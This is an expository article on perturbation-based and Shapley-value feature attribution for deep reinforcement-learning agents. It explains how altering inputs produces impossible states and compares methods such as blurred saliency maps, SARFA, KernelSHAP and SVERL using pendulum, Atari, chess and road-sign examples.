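# Perturbation-based feature attribution for deep reinforcement learning and the problem of impossible input states

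## How perturbation-based attribution works and how impossible states arise

Perturbation-based feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining why a trained reinforcement-learning agent chose a particular action. An analyst alters one part of the agent's input, runs the agent's network again and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the analyst concludes that this part of the input mattered to the decision. The procedure requires no retraining and no access to the network's internals, which is a large part of its appeal. But parts of an input usually depend on one another, so changing one while holding the rest fixed may give the network a combination that its environment could never produce.

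Reinforcement learning trains an agent through repeated interaction with an environment that returns rewards. At each step the agent receives a *state* $s$, which consists of *features* $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixels of a video game. Its *policy* $\pi$ maps the state to a probability $\pi(s,a)$ for each action $a$ (some policies return a single action instead), and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes that mapping. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return, meaning the discounted sum of future rewards, when the agent follows its policy from $s$. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The *state distribution* describes how often the agent meets each state while it follows its policy. Many agents receive only partial information about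 their environment, called an observation, but in work on attribution "state" mostly refers to whatever enters the network.

### Scoring a feature by altering it

To score feature $i$, the analyst replaces its value, leaves the other features alone, and calls the result $s'$. The score is the distance between the policy's outputs on the two inputs:

$$\text{score}_i(s) = \lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert^2,$$

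averaged over several versions of $s'$ if there are several candidate replacements. In 2025 Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, summarised the earlier methods for agents in roughly this form. The same recipe works with $V^\pi$ or $Q^\pi$ in place of $\pi$. Among the ten perturbation-based works on image inputs that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists, some compare the policy and the value function, some the Q-values, and one the advantage function (how much better an action is than the policy's average). The choice is not a formality. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) reports considerable differences between explaining how good an agent estimates its situation to be and explaining how good it estimates an action to be, although a network that outputs Q-values mixes the two.

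The best-known version comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur a small patch of the current game frame $I_t$:

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M) + A(I_t) \odot M.$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a mask that peaks at the chosen point and fades out around it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score is half the squared distance between the network's logits with and without the blur. Logits are the network's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities, and Greydanus and colleagues used them because they gave sharper pictures. They repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down the frame and laid the scores over the image as a heat map, or *saliency map*. If the blurred patch covers the ball in Pong, it smears the ball and makes its position less certain.

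The value that replaces a removed feature is called its *reference value*. It can be black, grey, a blur, a mean or the background. Greydanus and colleagues preferred blur because a grey square adds edges and colour that a network may react to. But blur isn't neutral either. The 2021 benchmark compared five perturbation methods and found that each map shows only how sensitive the agent is to the type of perturbation used to make it, including blur.

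### How a changed feature makes an impossible state

The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* environment, a standard exercise in which the agent applies torque to swing a rod upright, gives a simple example of an impossible state. The network receives $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and the angular velocity, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright. Suppose the first two entries are (0.6, 0.8), which means the rod is leaning about 53 degrees. To score the cosine's importance, an analyst sets it to 0 and gets (0, 0.8). No angle has this cosine and sine, because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ for every angle. Checking the values against the environment's documented ranges would not catch the error, since the cosine and sine are each allowed to be anything from −1 to 1.

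Some changes to a single feature still give a possible state. For example, the pair (−0.6, 0.8) corresponds to a real angle, about 127 degrees from upright. But when the sine is fixed at 0.8, the only possible change to the cosine is from 0.6 to −0.6, which moves the rod from above the pivot to below it, so no small change to the cosine alone gives a possible state.

No equation ties angular velocity to the angle, so a rod that leans at 53 degrees and spins at top speed is a possible state, though an agent that has learned to balance may almost never encounter it. Such rare states are also a problem, but a milder one, because they still have a true expected return, which the network may estimate badly, while the impossible state (0, 0.8) has none.

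Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give the general form of the constraint. If $d$ underlying quantities generate $n$ features, the features obey $n - d$ equations, apart from noise, and changing features independently generally breaks those equations. The pendulum has three features and two underlying quantities, angle and speed, so its features obey one equation.

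Atari agents often receive the last four frames as a stack, because one frame shows where a ball is but not where it is heading. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), each stack holds four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A few moving objects and a score determine nearly all of these numbers. If an analyst erases a ball in mid-flight from only the third frame, the stack shows a ball that travels, vanishes and reappears further along its path, which doesn't happen in ordinary play of Breakout. The third frame might be unremarkable by itself, since the screen has no ball between lives, but the combination of frames is impossible. Greydanus and colleagues' agent had a memory instead of a stack, but their method also alters the current frame and leaves the earlier ones intact, so a blurred ball follows a run of sharp ones.

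Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, attribute the problem to saliency methods changing the pixels after the game has drawn them. A game program keeps an internal record of positions, bricks and scores, and draws the pixels from that record. The edited image therefore matches no record, and the network's function "may not be well-defined" on it.

Editing whole objects avoids some impossible states, but not all. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a game agent whose input has separate layers for tanks, hit points, size, allegiance and type of building. Its perturbations turn a friend into an enemy, turn a city into a fort, or change an object's hit points by 30 per cent, and most of the resulting states could plausibly occur in play. But the method removes a tank by zeroing its pixels in the tank layer, and unless the other layers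 change to match, the input still includes hit points and an allegiance where there is no tank.

This affects the score because one of its two terms, $\pi(s')$, is the policy's output on the altered input. The other, $\pi(s)$, is its output on a state that the agent met. Training may never have corrected the policy at $s'$, and Frye and colleagues warn that a neural network can misbehave badly at such points. Two policies that agree on every angle of the pendulum can still receive different scores only because they differ at (0, 0.8).

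### Missing features and the Shapley value

An analyst can average over values that the missing feature might have had instead of inserting one fixed reference value. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features, $C$ the set that stays known, and $\bar{C}$ the rest. A trained policy needs a full state, so the analyst has to define what it returns when only the features in $C$ are known. This definition is called the *characteristic function*, $f(C)$, and there are two usual choices for it.

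*Marginal replacement* draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$f_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi\big((s_C, S_{\bar{C}}),\, a\big)\big].$$

*Conditional replacement* draws only from states that share the known values:

$$f_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

In both formulas, $S$ is a state drawn at random from the agent's state distribution. If only the pendulum's sine is known, at 0.8, marginal replacement may take the cosine from an upright rod and produce (1, 0.8), a point outside the circle. Conditional replacement can return only a cosine of 0.6 or −0.6, weighted by how often the agent visits each of the two states. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where marginal replacement can combine "never married" with "husband". The conditional version is much harder to compute. Continuous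 feature values almost never repeat exactly in the data, so the analyst has to model the conditional distribution or approximate the average in some other way.

Given a characteristic function, the *Shapley value* divides the output among the features. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

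$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. The values add up to $f(F) - f(\emptyset)$, the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none. Features that always make the same difference get the same value, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If an agent chooses at random between two policies, each feature's value is the average of its values under the two, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953, for players in a cooperative game, that no other division has all these properties. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends the result to the features of an agent's state.

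Altering one feature at a time keeps only the term of the sum in which $i$ is added last. The full sum covers many more combinations, so marginal replacement produces many more impossible states. The pendulum's three features form eight sets of known features. In four of them, exactly one of cosine and sine is known, and marginal replacement takes the other from a different moment.

### Three complaints that often run together

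Critics object that the altered input is impossible, that changing features one at a time misses those that act jointly, and that the highest-scoring features, shown together, need not reproduce the action. A method can have any one of these faults without the others, and fixing one may not fix another.

The pendulum example illustrates only the problem of impossible inputs. Beechey and colleagues give an example of a separate problem, features that act jointly. A vehicle reaches a junction where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. It turns right if it reads either "right" or "10 miles", and picks a side at random if it can read neither. With both entries visible, the probability of turning right is 1, and it stays 1 if either entry alone is hidden. One-at-a-time scoring therefore gives both features zero, although together they determine the decision. The Shapley value of each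 is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$. The example involves no impossible sign, because Beechey and colleagues stipulate what the vehicle does when an entry is missing. Conversely, computing Shapley values with marginal replacement accounts for joint effects but still runs the network on impossible states.

The features credited with an action can fail to reproduce it on their own because features can act jointly. Suppose a vehicle brakes when sensor A and at least one of sensors B and C are on, and all three are currently on. Switching off A stops the braking, but switching off only B or only C changes nothing, so perturbing one sensor at a time attributes the braking entirely to A. However, the policy does not brake when only A is on. If the sensors can vary freely, every input in this test is possible, so this failure does not require impossible states.

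The same failure can also have a more mundane cause. The usual check multiplies the image by its saliency map, so a ball with a score of 0.3 appears at 30 per cent of its brightness, and the policy may respond differently to a dim ball even if the ranking is sound. When Zuo and colleagues ran a check of this type in 2025 on maps made with Greydanus's method, the masked image reproduced the agent's action 16.9 per cent of the time in Super Mario Bros. and 92.7 per cent in a driving simulator. This wide spread suggests that the failure depends heavily on the environment and the agent. The check also has a weakness, because a masked image is generally not a possible state of the game either.

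Zuo and colleagues shifted their emphasis among these complaints. The abstract of their 2024 preprint, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues), objects to impossible inputs on the grounds that, because each perturbation is independent, "the joint state of the perturbed inputs may not be physically meaningful". Read literally, this fits methods that hide many random regions at once better than it fits Greydanus's, which alters one patch per run and so creates a mismatch between that patch and the rest of the input. The evidence that follows also doesn't quite address the objection. It consists of saliency maps that highlight nearly everything, or regions without meaningful objects, and impossible inputs may or may not have caused these defects. The preprint also argues that preset perturbations may never find the set of pixels that triggers a decision, which is close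 to the complaint about joint action but is an argument about limited search.

The 2025 conference paper, which introduces a revised version of the same learned mask, VisionMask, leads with the other two complaints. Zuo and colleagues argue that perturbations ignore the joint impact of features, so the map laid over the state fails to reproduce the agent's action. The objection to impossible inputs is reduced to one sentence in the review of related work.

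## The case for perturbing the input directly

A trained policy is a function, so an analyst can evaluate it on any array of numbers of the right size, even one the environment could not produce. Researchers who perturb inputs directly see this as the main strength of their approach. They need no simulator, no model of how states arise and no second network that imitates the first. Saulières calls a method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box in this way. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) applied their version to Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead and scores positions with heuristics. Gradient methods, which compute how steeply the output changes with each input, don't work on Stockfish because it isn't fully differentiable.

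The alternatives also had clear weaknesses when this work began. Some explanation methods needed an exact model of the environment and a policy that worked on human-readable features, and others explained a simplified stand-in for the policy. Greydanus and colleagues wanted to explain the original policy directly. They rejected gradients because following the gradient tends to move an image away from realistic images, in directions without physical meaning, an objection that critics now raise against perturbation. They considered blur more meaningful than a gradient step because it at least changes the picture in a way that a person can imagine, and they suggested that this was why their maps were easier to read.

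### Blurring patches of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues scored each patch twice, because their agents' network returned both a policy and a value estimate. Alongside the logit score from the previous section, they computed half the squared change in the value estimate:

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t})\big)^2.$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to the present one, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with a patch of the last frame blurred. The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, and the mask was a Gaussian with a standard deviation of five pixels. Centring a patch on every fifth pixel in each direction requires 256 altered frames per map.

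Their main test used agents whose reliance on certain pixels they already knew. They trained agents to predict a strong expert agent's policy in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, using frames with "hint pixels" at the top that encoded the expert's most probable move. Control agents had the same training but saw random values in the hint pixels. All the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with high scores on the hint pixels for the agents that could use them.

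This result supports direct perturbation because the method found the right pixels even though it used impossible inputs. A genuine hint always marks one action sharply, so the modified game never produces a smeared one. But the test is easy, because an agent that copies its answer from one corner of the screen depends overwhelmingly on that corner. A method could pass this test and still rank several moderately important features badly.

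Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 11 (35.5 per cent) to 18 (58.1 per cent). Every student saw the videos without maps first, so some or all of the increase could have come from the second viewing rather than the maps.

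The maps were also useful for debugging. For several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, they showed low scores on the ghosts and high scores on the corridors. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. The maps only had to suggest where to look, since the researchers could confirm the fault without them.

Other interpretations of the maps are less certain. Just before a winning shot in Pong, the scores were concentrated on the agent's own paddle and hardly touched the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent, since the ball's path was deterministic and needed little attention in each frame. However, the agent also had a memory of earlier frames, which the method did not blur. A low score for the ball means that blurring it in the current frame had little effect, but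 the agent may still have depended heavily on the ball's earlier positions. When Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory's values by 1 per cent, the effect was largest just before the ball met the paddle, though they acknowledged that the policy might be most sensitive to any perturbation at that moment.

### Painting over objects

A patch of pixels is an awkward unit for an explanation, because people describe games in terms of ghosts and pellets. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore removed whole objects. They found the objects by template matching, which slides a stored picture of each object across the frame and marks the places where it fits. They then painted over one object $O$ at a time in the background colour, called the result $s_O$, and computed

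$$w_O = Q(s,a) - Q(s_O,a)$$

for the chosen action $a$. The score keeps its sign, which the squared scores of Greydanus and colleagues do not. A positive score means that the agent expects more reward with the object present, and a negative score means that removing the object raises the expected reward. The cost grows with the number of objects, as the companion paper *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also notes, and a game screen usually has few enough for this to be cheap.

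Removing a whole object can produce a possible state. A Ms. Pac-Man maze with one pellet fewer is common in play, but a maze without Ms. Pac-Man is not. However, the agent received four frames and a set of extra layers that marked each type of object in the latest frame. Iyer and colleagues do not specify whether they also erased the object from the earlier frames and from its layer. If they did not, removing even a pellet would have made the input inconsistent.

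They tested the maps on 40 participants. In a matching task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three saliency frames came from that clip or another. They were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. In a prediction task, one group saw saliency maps, the other saw screenshots, and both predicted where Ms. Pac-Man would go next. The saliency group scored 58.0 per cent and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, a difference that was not significant.

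The averages hide large differences between trials. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected her to go for the cherry, while 60 per cent of the saliency group correctly predicted that she would continue down. The saliency group also had less information, since the maps did not show the maze walls or identify the objects. Iyer and colleagues took the equal scores as a sign that both kinds of picture were useful. That is reasonable up to a point, but the screenshots did better than the maps in another trial.

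### Separating the chosen action from the others

Puri and colleagues argued that both methods highlight features that are irrelevant to the action being explained. Their example is a chess position in which Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so the changes in $V$ and $Q$ are both large. Removing a black pawn on c6 improves a different bishop move without changing the value of the chosen move, but it still changes the policy's output as a whole.

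Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the Q-values before and after the perturbation. It first converts them into relative preferences with a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total. For the chosen action $\hat{a}$,

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a}).$$

A change that shifts all Q-values equally leaves $\Delta p$ at zero. SARFA then applies a softmax to the remaining actions alone, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how far the perturbation moves that distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

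$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}.$$

$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities,

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p},$$

which is low whenever either of them is low.

As an invented example, suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent plays the first. The softmax preference for that move is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) = 0.67$. The table gives the effect of removing a knight that the chosen move depends on, a queen that raises the Q-value of every move, and a pawn that lowers the Q-value of the third move.

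| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Fall in Q of the chosen move | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Queen | 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Iyer's formula gives the knight and the queen the same score, while SARFA clearly separates them. The pawn is a harder case because removing it leaves the chosen move's Q-value at 2 but improves a rival move, so the chosen move's relative preference falls from 0.67 to 0.24. The preferences among the two other moves change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.12 and 0.88, which gives $D = 0.83$ and $K = 0.55$. This lowers the pawn's SARFA score to 0.48, from the 0.59 it would have with $K = 1$. Iyer's simpler formula would give the pawn a score of zero.

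The softmax also makes the scores depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, an agent that always picks the highest Q-value behaves as before, but the knight's score rises from 0.62 to almost 1.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 40 chess players of club strength, with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, who tried to solve 15 puzzles with or without a saliency map. Their table reports these results:

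| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The accompanying text describes Iyer's maps as slightly better than no map, which contradicts the table, so the table's row for Iyer deserves little weight. The text and the table agree that Greydanus's maps confused players by highlighting unrelated pieces.

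A second test compared the scores with human judgement. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, so it ranked an important piece above an unimportant one in about 92 per cent of pairs. This figure stayed the same when the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each board. Agreement with experts is a sensible target when each puzzle has one correct move, although it assumes that the engine finds the move for the reasons a person would give.

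Neither test provides much evidence about impossible inputs. In chess, all three methods start by removing pieces, so the test compares their scoring formulas. A board with one piece fewer is also usually legal, and an engine has to evaluate such boards anyway. For Atari, SARFA uses Greydanus's blur, and Puri and colleagues give example images but no scores. They prohibited the removal of kings, but warn that perturbations may still produce invalid states, such as Pong without a paddle. They also warn that scoring each feature independently ignores dependencies and "may lead to incorrect saliency maps".

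### Later use as a cross-check

The older methods are still used, often for comparison, as in the 2025 test by Zuo and colleagues. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used Greydanus-style perturbation to check results from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards through its layers and so needs access to its internals. They summed the saliency of the pixels in each object and tracked the totals through training.

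Perturbation was the less precise method in these experiments. Across 50 agents for each version of a custom Pong game, it assigned more than 60 per cent of its relevance to the background, as did two gradient methods. Patch size could explain part of this, since a patch wider than the ball also alters the background around it.

The main findings in Breakout still held when the saliency method changed. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values from stored experience, had about 60 per cent of their object saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy from recent play. Perturbation and the gradient methods also found that DQN and QR-DQN relied strongly on the bricks. Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks and let the agents play. The scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed during much of training, while those of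 the A2C and PPO agents barely changed. Recolouring the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is good evidence that saliency can indicate which disturbances will harm an agent, though the saliency figures come mainly from relevance propagation, and perturbation was used only to confirm the pattern.

### Filling in missing numbers with KernelSHAP

Robots and simulated vehicles usually supply a short list of numbers instead of an image, and a common way to explain their decisions is to estimate Shapley values. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. With 27 features there are about 134 million sets of known features, and each needs its own estimate of what the policy would do. KernelSHAP, one of the approximation methods in the SHAP framework, uses a sample of these sets. It keeps the values of the known features, fills in the others from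 a store of *background data*, and runs the policy on the result. It then fits a linear model,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is known and 0 if not. The fit gives most weight to sets with very few or very many known features. The coefficients $\phi_j$ are the estimated Shapley values, and $\phi_0$ is the agent's average action over the background data, so the estimates explain how the present action differs from that average.

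KernelSHAP uses marginal replacement, which can create impossible states. In Lunar Lander, a common test environment, the state includes the craft's height and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. KernelSHAP can combine a height well above the surface with a ground-contact flag recorded just after landing.

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues studied the method on Lunar Lander and five simulated robots. They first tested how much background data it needs. They recorded ten episodes per agent, reduced the data to between 1 and 100 points, and compared the resulting SHAP values with those from 1,000 points. Five points were enough to bring the error well below the normal spread of the values. With random sampling, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ points. Using cluster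 centres instead gave smaller errors and added only seconds to a calculation that could take hours.

These results show that KernelSHAP converges quickly, but not that its answer is right, because the reference values came from the same marginal replacement with more data. Clustering may even add impossible values, since a cluster centre is an average of states and that average may not be a possible state. For example, when the sine of the pendulum's angle is 0.8, the cosine can be either 0.6 or −0.6. The midpoint of those two states has a sine of 0.8 and a cosine of 0, which is the impossible state from the previous section.

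The second experiment tested the SHAP values against the agent's behaviour. Engelhardt and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP values of each feature over 1,000 states, scaled them by how much each action normally varied, and averaged over the action dimensions to get one importance score per feature. They then "blinded" the agent to one feature at a time by fixing it at its mean, and ran 100 episodes. If the scores are informative, blinding the agent to a more important feature should lower the return more, so importance should correlate negatively with the return after blinding.

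| Environment | Features | Action dimensions | Correlation of importance with return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |

The scores worked well on the two environments with the fewest features and moderately well on three others. They failed on Hopper, a one-legged robot, because fixing any feature made the agent's return collapse. To test whether the task requires every feature, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents with one feature held at zero from the start. Most of these agents reached returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original agent. So the original agent's policy depended on every feature, even though most of them are not individually necessary for the task.

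In other cases, features with low importance scores turned out to be vital when missing, and the failed episodes typically ended with the robot falling over. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that unstable robots are more prone to this mismatch, and that SHAP may handle interactions between features poorly. Another possible reason is that the importance score measures how much an action changes at one moment, while a small error repeated at every step can topple a hopping robot.

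### An agent with a failed sensor

The most principled defence of direct perturbation is that "impossible" inputs can occur when a sensor fails. Some rotary encoders transmit the sine and cosine of an angle as separate signals. If the cosine channel of a pendulum jams at 0 while the rod leans at 53 degrees, the controller receives the pair (0, 0.8), which no angle produces. The controller still outputs a torque that moves the rod, so there is good reason to test its response to such inputs before deploying it.

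Engelhardt's experiment with blinded agents comes close to a test of this kind, although it was designed to check importance scores. Fixing a feature at its mean is like having one sensor stuck at a typical reading while the others keep working. The results include failures an engineer would want to know about, such as Hopper's collapse after the loss of any single feature. In Swimmer, a chain of segments that moves by bending at two joints, fixing the angle of the front segment split the episodes into very good and very bad ones. The agent could no longer tell which side the segment was on, and it came to a standstill if it moved the wrong way.

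Beylier and colleagues raise a similar concern about a simulated arm that presses buttons. Because the buttons never moved, the agent could rely largely on signals about the arm's own position and forces, and they warn that such reliance "may fail under missing or unreliable channels". In a follow-up, they moved the buttons during training instead of cutting off a channel. The result supports the claim that the agent relied on redundant information, but it doesn't measure the effect of a fault.

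The defence also requires the replacement to resemble a plausible fault, and a frozen reading, a zero and a burst of noise may all have different effects. A blurred patch could stand for a smear on a camera lens, but it is harder to think of a camera fault that removes one ghost and fills in the corridor behind it. KernelSHAP fits the defence badly because many of its samples replace half the features at once with readings from other moments, as few real faults would.

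It also matters which output the analyst records. The action probabilities at (0, 0.8) determine what a pendulum with a jammed sensor will do, but the value estimate at that point is not a reliable prediction of its expected return. That return depends on how the controller behaves for as long as the fault lasts, and the network learned its estimates with working sensors. Q-values are unreliable as forecasts of reward for the same reason, although their ranking still determines the action of an agent that picks the highest one.

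Even for questions about faults, a score from one time step is only a substitute for running the agent with the fault in place, and Hopper is a case where it is a poor one. If a simulator is available, simulating the fault is better, and the score is mainly useful for choosing which of many possible faults to simulate first. The ability to query the policy on any input matters most when there is no simulator, because the score may then be the only evidence available.

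None of this explains why an agent with working sensors acted as it did. As the previous section noted, two pendulum controllers that agree in every real state can still get different scores for the cosine. That difference matters to a maintenance engineer, because perhaps only one controller still behaves sensibly when the cosine input jams. It doesn't help someone who asks why both controllers pushed left at 53 degrees. A defender can reply that the scores describe how each network computes its output, which is a fact about the network in every state, and that a feature the network never uses should score zero. But that reply changes the question from what in the situation led to the push to how the network would respond if its inputs stopped agreeing with one another.

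## The case for filling in values that occur together

Someone who asks why a working pendulum controller pushed left at 53 degrees wants an answer about states the controller can be in. Conditional replacement is meant to give that answer by filling in missing features only from states that share the known values.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) built a framework called SVERL on this idea in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They pointed out that earlier researchers had run the SHAP software package directly on policies and value functions, and that the package's approximations all treat features as independent. In a longer 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues argue that this assumption matters because nobody can interpret a change in the policy's output if the policy was responding to an undefined state.

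They also considered two other ways to find out what an agent would do without some of its features. One is to train a new agent on each subset of features. Training may not converge when the agent sees only part of the state, and if it does, the new agent has learned to solve a different problem from the original agent's. The other is to put a special "unknown" value in the input, but a network that wasn't trained with this value won't necessarily treat it as missing information. The conditional average requires neither retraining nor a special value.

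### The closest policy that sees fewer features

Let $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ be the share of the agent's visits that go to state $s'$, counting only visits to states with the known values $s_C$. SVERL's characteristic function for behaviour is the conditional average from the first section, written here as a policy $\mu$:

$$\mu(s_C, a) = \mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

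If $C$ contains every feature, this is the original $\pi(s,a)$. If $C$ is empty, it is the agent's average probability of choosing $a$ over all the non-terminal states it visits. Every term in the sum is the policy's output on a complete state that the agent visits, so no term depends on how the network behaves at impossible inputs. Two pendulum controllers that agree in every real state, and therefore visit the same states, get the same scores.

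Many other averages would also avoid impossible states. Beechey and colleagues justify this one by proving that $\mu$ is the closest policy to $\pi$, in mean squared error, among all policies that see only the features in $C$. The reason is short. For any rival $g$ that sees only those features,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(S,a) - g(S_C,a))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(S,a) - \mu(S_C,a))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(S_C,a) - g(S_C,a))^2\big].$$

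The cross term is zero because $\pi - \mu$ averages to zero over any group of states that share the known values. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is zero only if $g$ agrees with $\mu$ in the states the agent visits. So the gap between $\mu$ and $\pi$ measures how much of the agent's behaviour an observer can't predict without seeing the missing features.

"Closest" refers to the action probabilities, and a policy that is close in this sense may still perform badly. The problem is clearest with continuous actions, where SVERL averages the agent's expected action instead of a probability. If a vehicle swerves left around an obstacle in half of the matching states and right in the other half, the average action is to drive straight into it. The average can still serve as a baseline for measuring information, but it doesn't plausibly describe what the vehicle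 would do.

### The road sign

Beechey and colleagues work through the calculation with the vehicle and road sign from the first section. They had to stipulate there what the vehicle does when it can't read an entry, but here that rule follows from how often the vehicle visits each state. The vehicle passes two junctions on each trip. At the first, the sign shows "right, 10 miles" and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign shows "left, 2 miles" and the vehicle turns left. Each state therefore accounts for half of its visits.

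At the first junction, the policy turns right with probability 1 when both the direction and the distance are visible. If only one of them is visible, the first junction is still the only matching state, so the probability is still 1. If neither is visible, the vehicle could be at either junction, and the probability is 0.5. These probabilities are the same as in the first section, so the direction and the distance again get 0.25 each. The same calculation for the left turn at the second junction also gives each feature 0.25. Marginal replacement would also run the policy on signs that the vehicle never sees, such as "right, 2 miles", and may divide the credit differently.

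These values apply to one state at a time. At the second junction, each feature contributes −0.25 to the probability of turning right, which cancels the 0.25 from the first. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's contribution to an action's probability always averages to zero over the states the agent visits. An analyst who wants a general ranking of features has to average something else, such as the absolute values.

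### Why behaviour, outcomes and predictions need separate calculations

A feature can change an agent's action without changing its expected return. At the first junction, for example, turning left would have led to the destination by a route of the same length. SVERL therefore has a second characteristic function for outcomes, which gives the expected return if the agent follows $\mu$ whenever it is in the state being explained and its original policy everywhere else.

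Suppose each turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10. The return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, hiding the sign has no effect on the return, so both features get zero. At the second, a vehicle that sees neither entry turns the wrong way half the time and leaves the map with a return of −1, so its expected return is $\tfrac{1}{2}(9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 4$. Either entry alone restores the return to 9, so each gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(9-4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(9-9) = 2.5$.

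The third calculation averages the value estimate over matching states without changing the agent's behaviour, so it measures how knowing each feature affects an observer's prediction of the return. An observer who sees neither entry expects a return of 8.5. Seeing either entry lowers this prediction to 8 at the first junction or raises it to 9 at the second.

| Sign | Credit to each feature for the turn taken | For the outcome | For the prediction |
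|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

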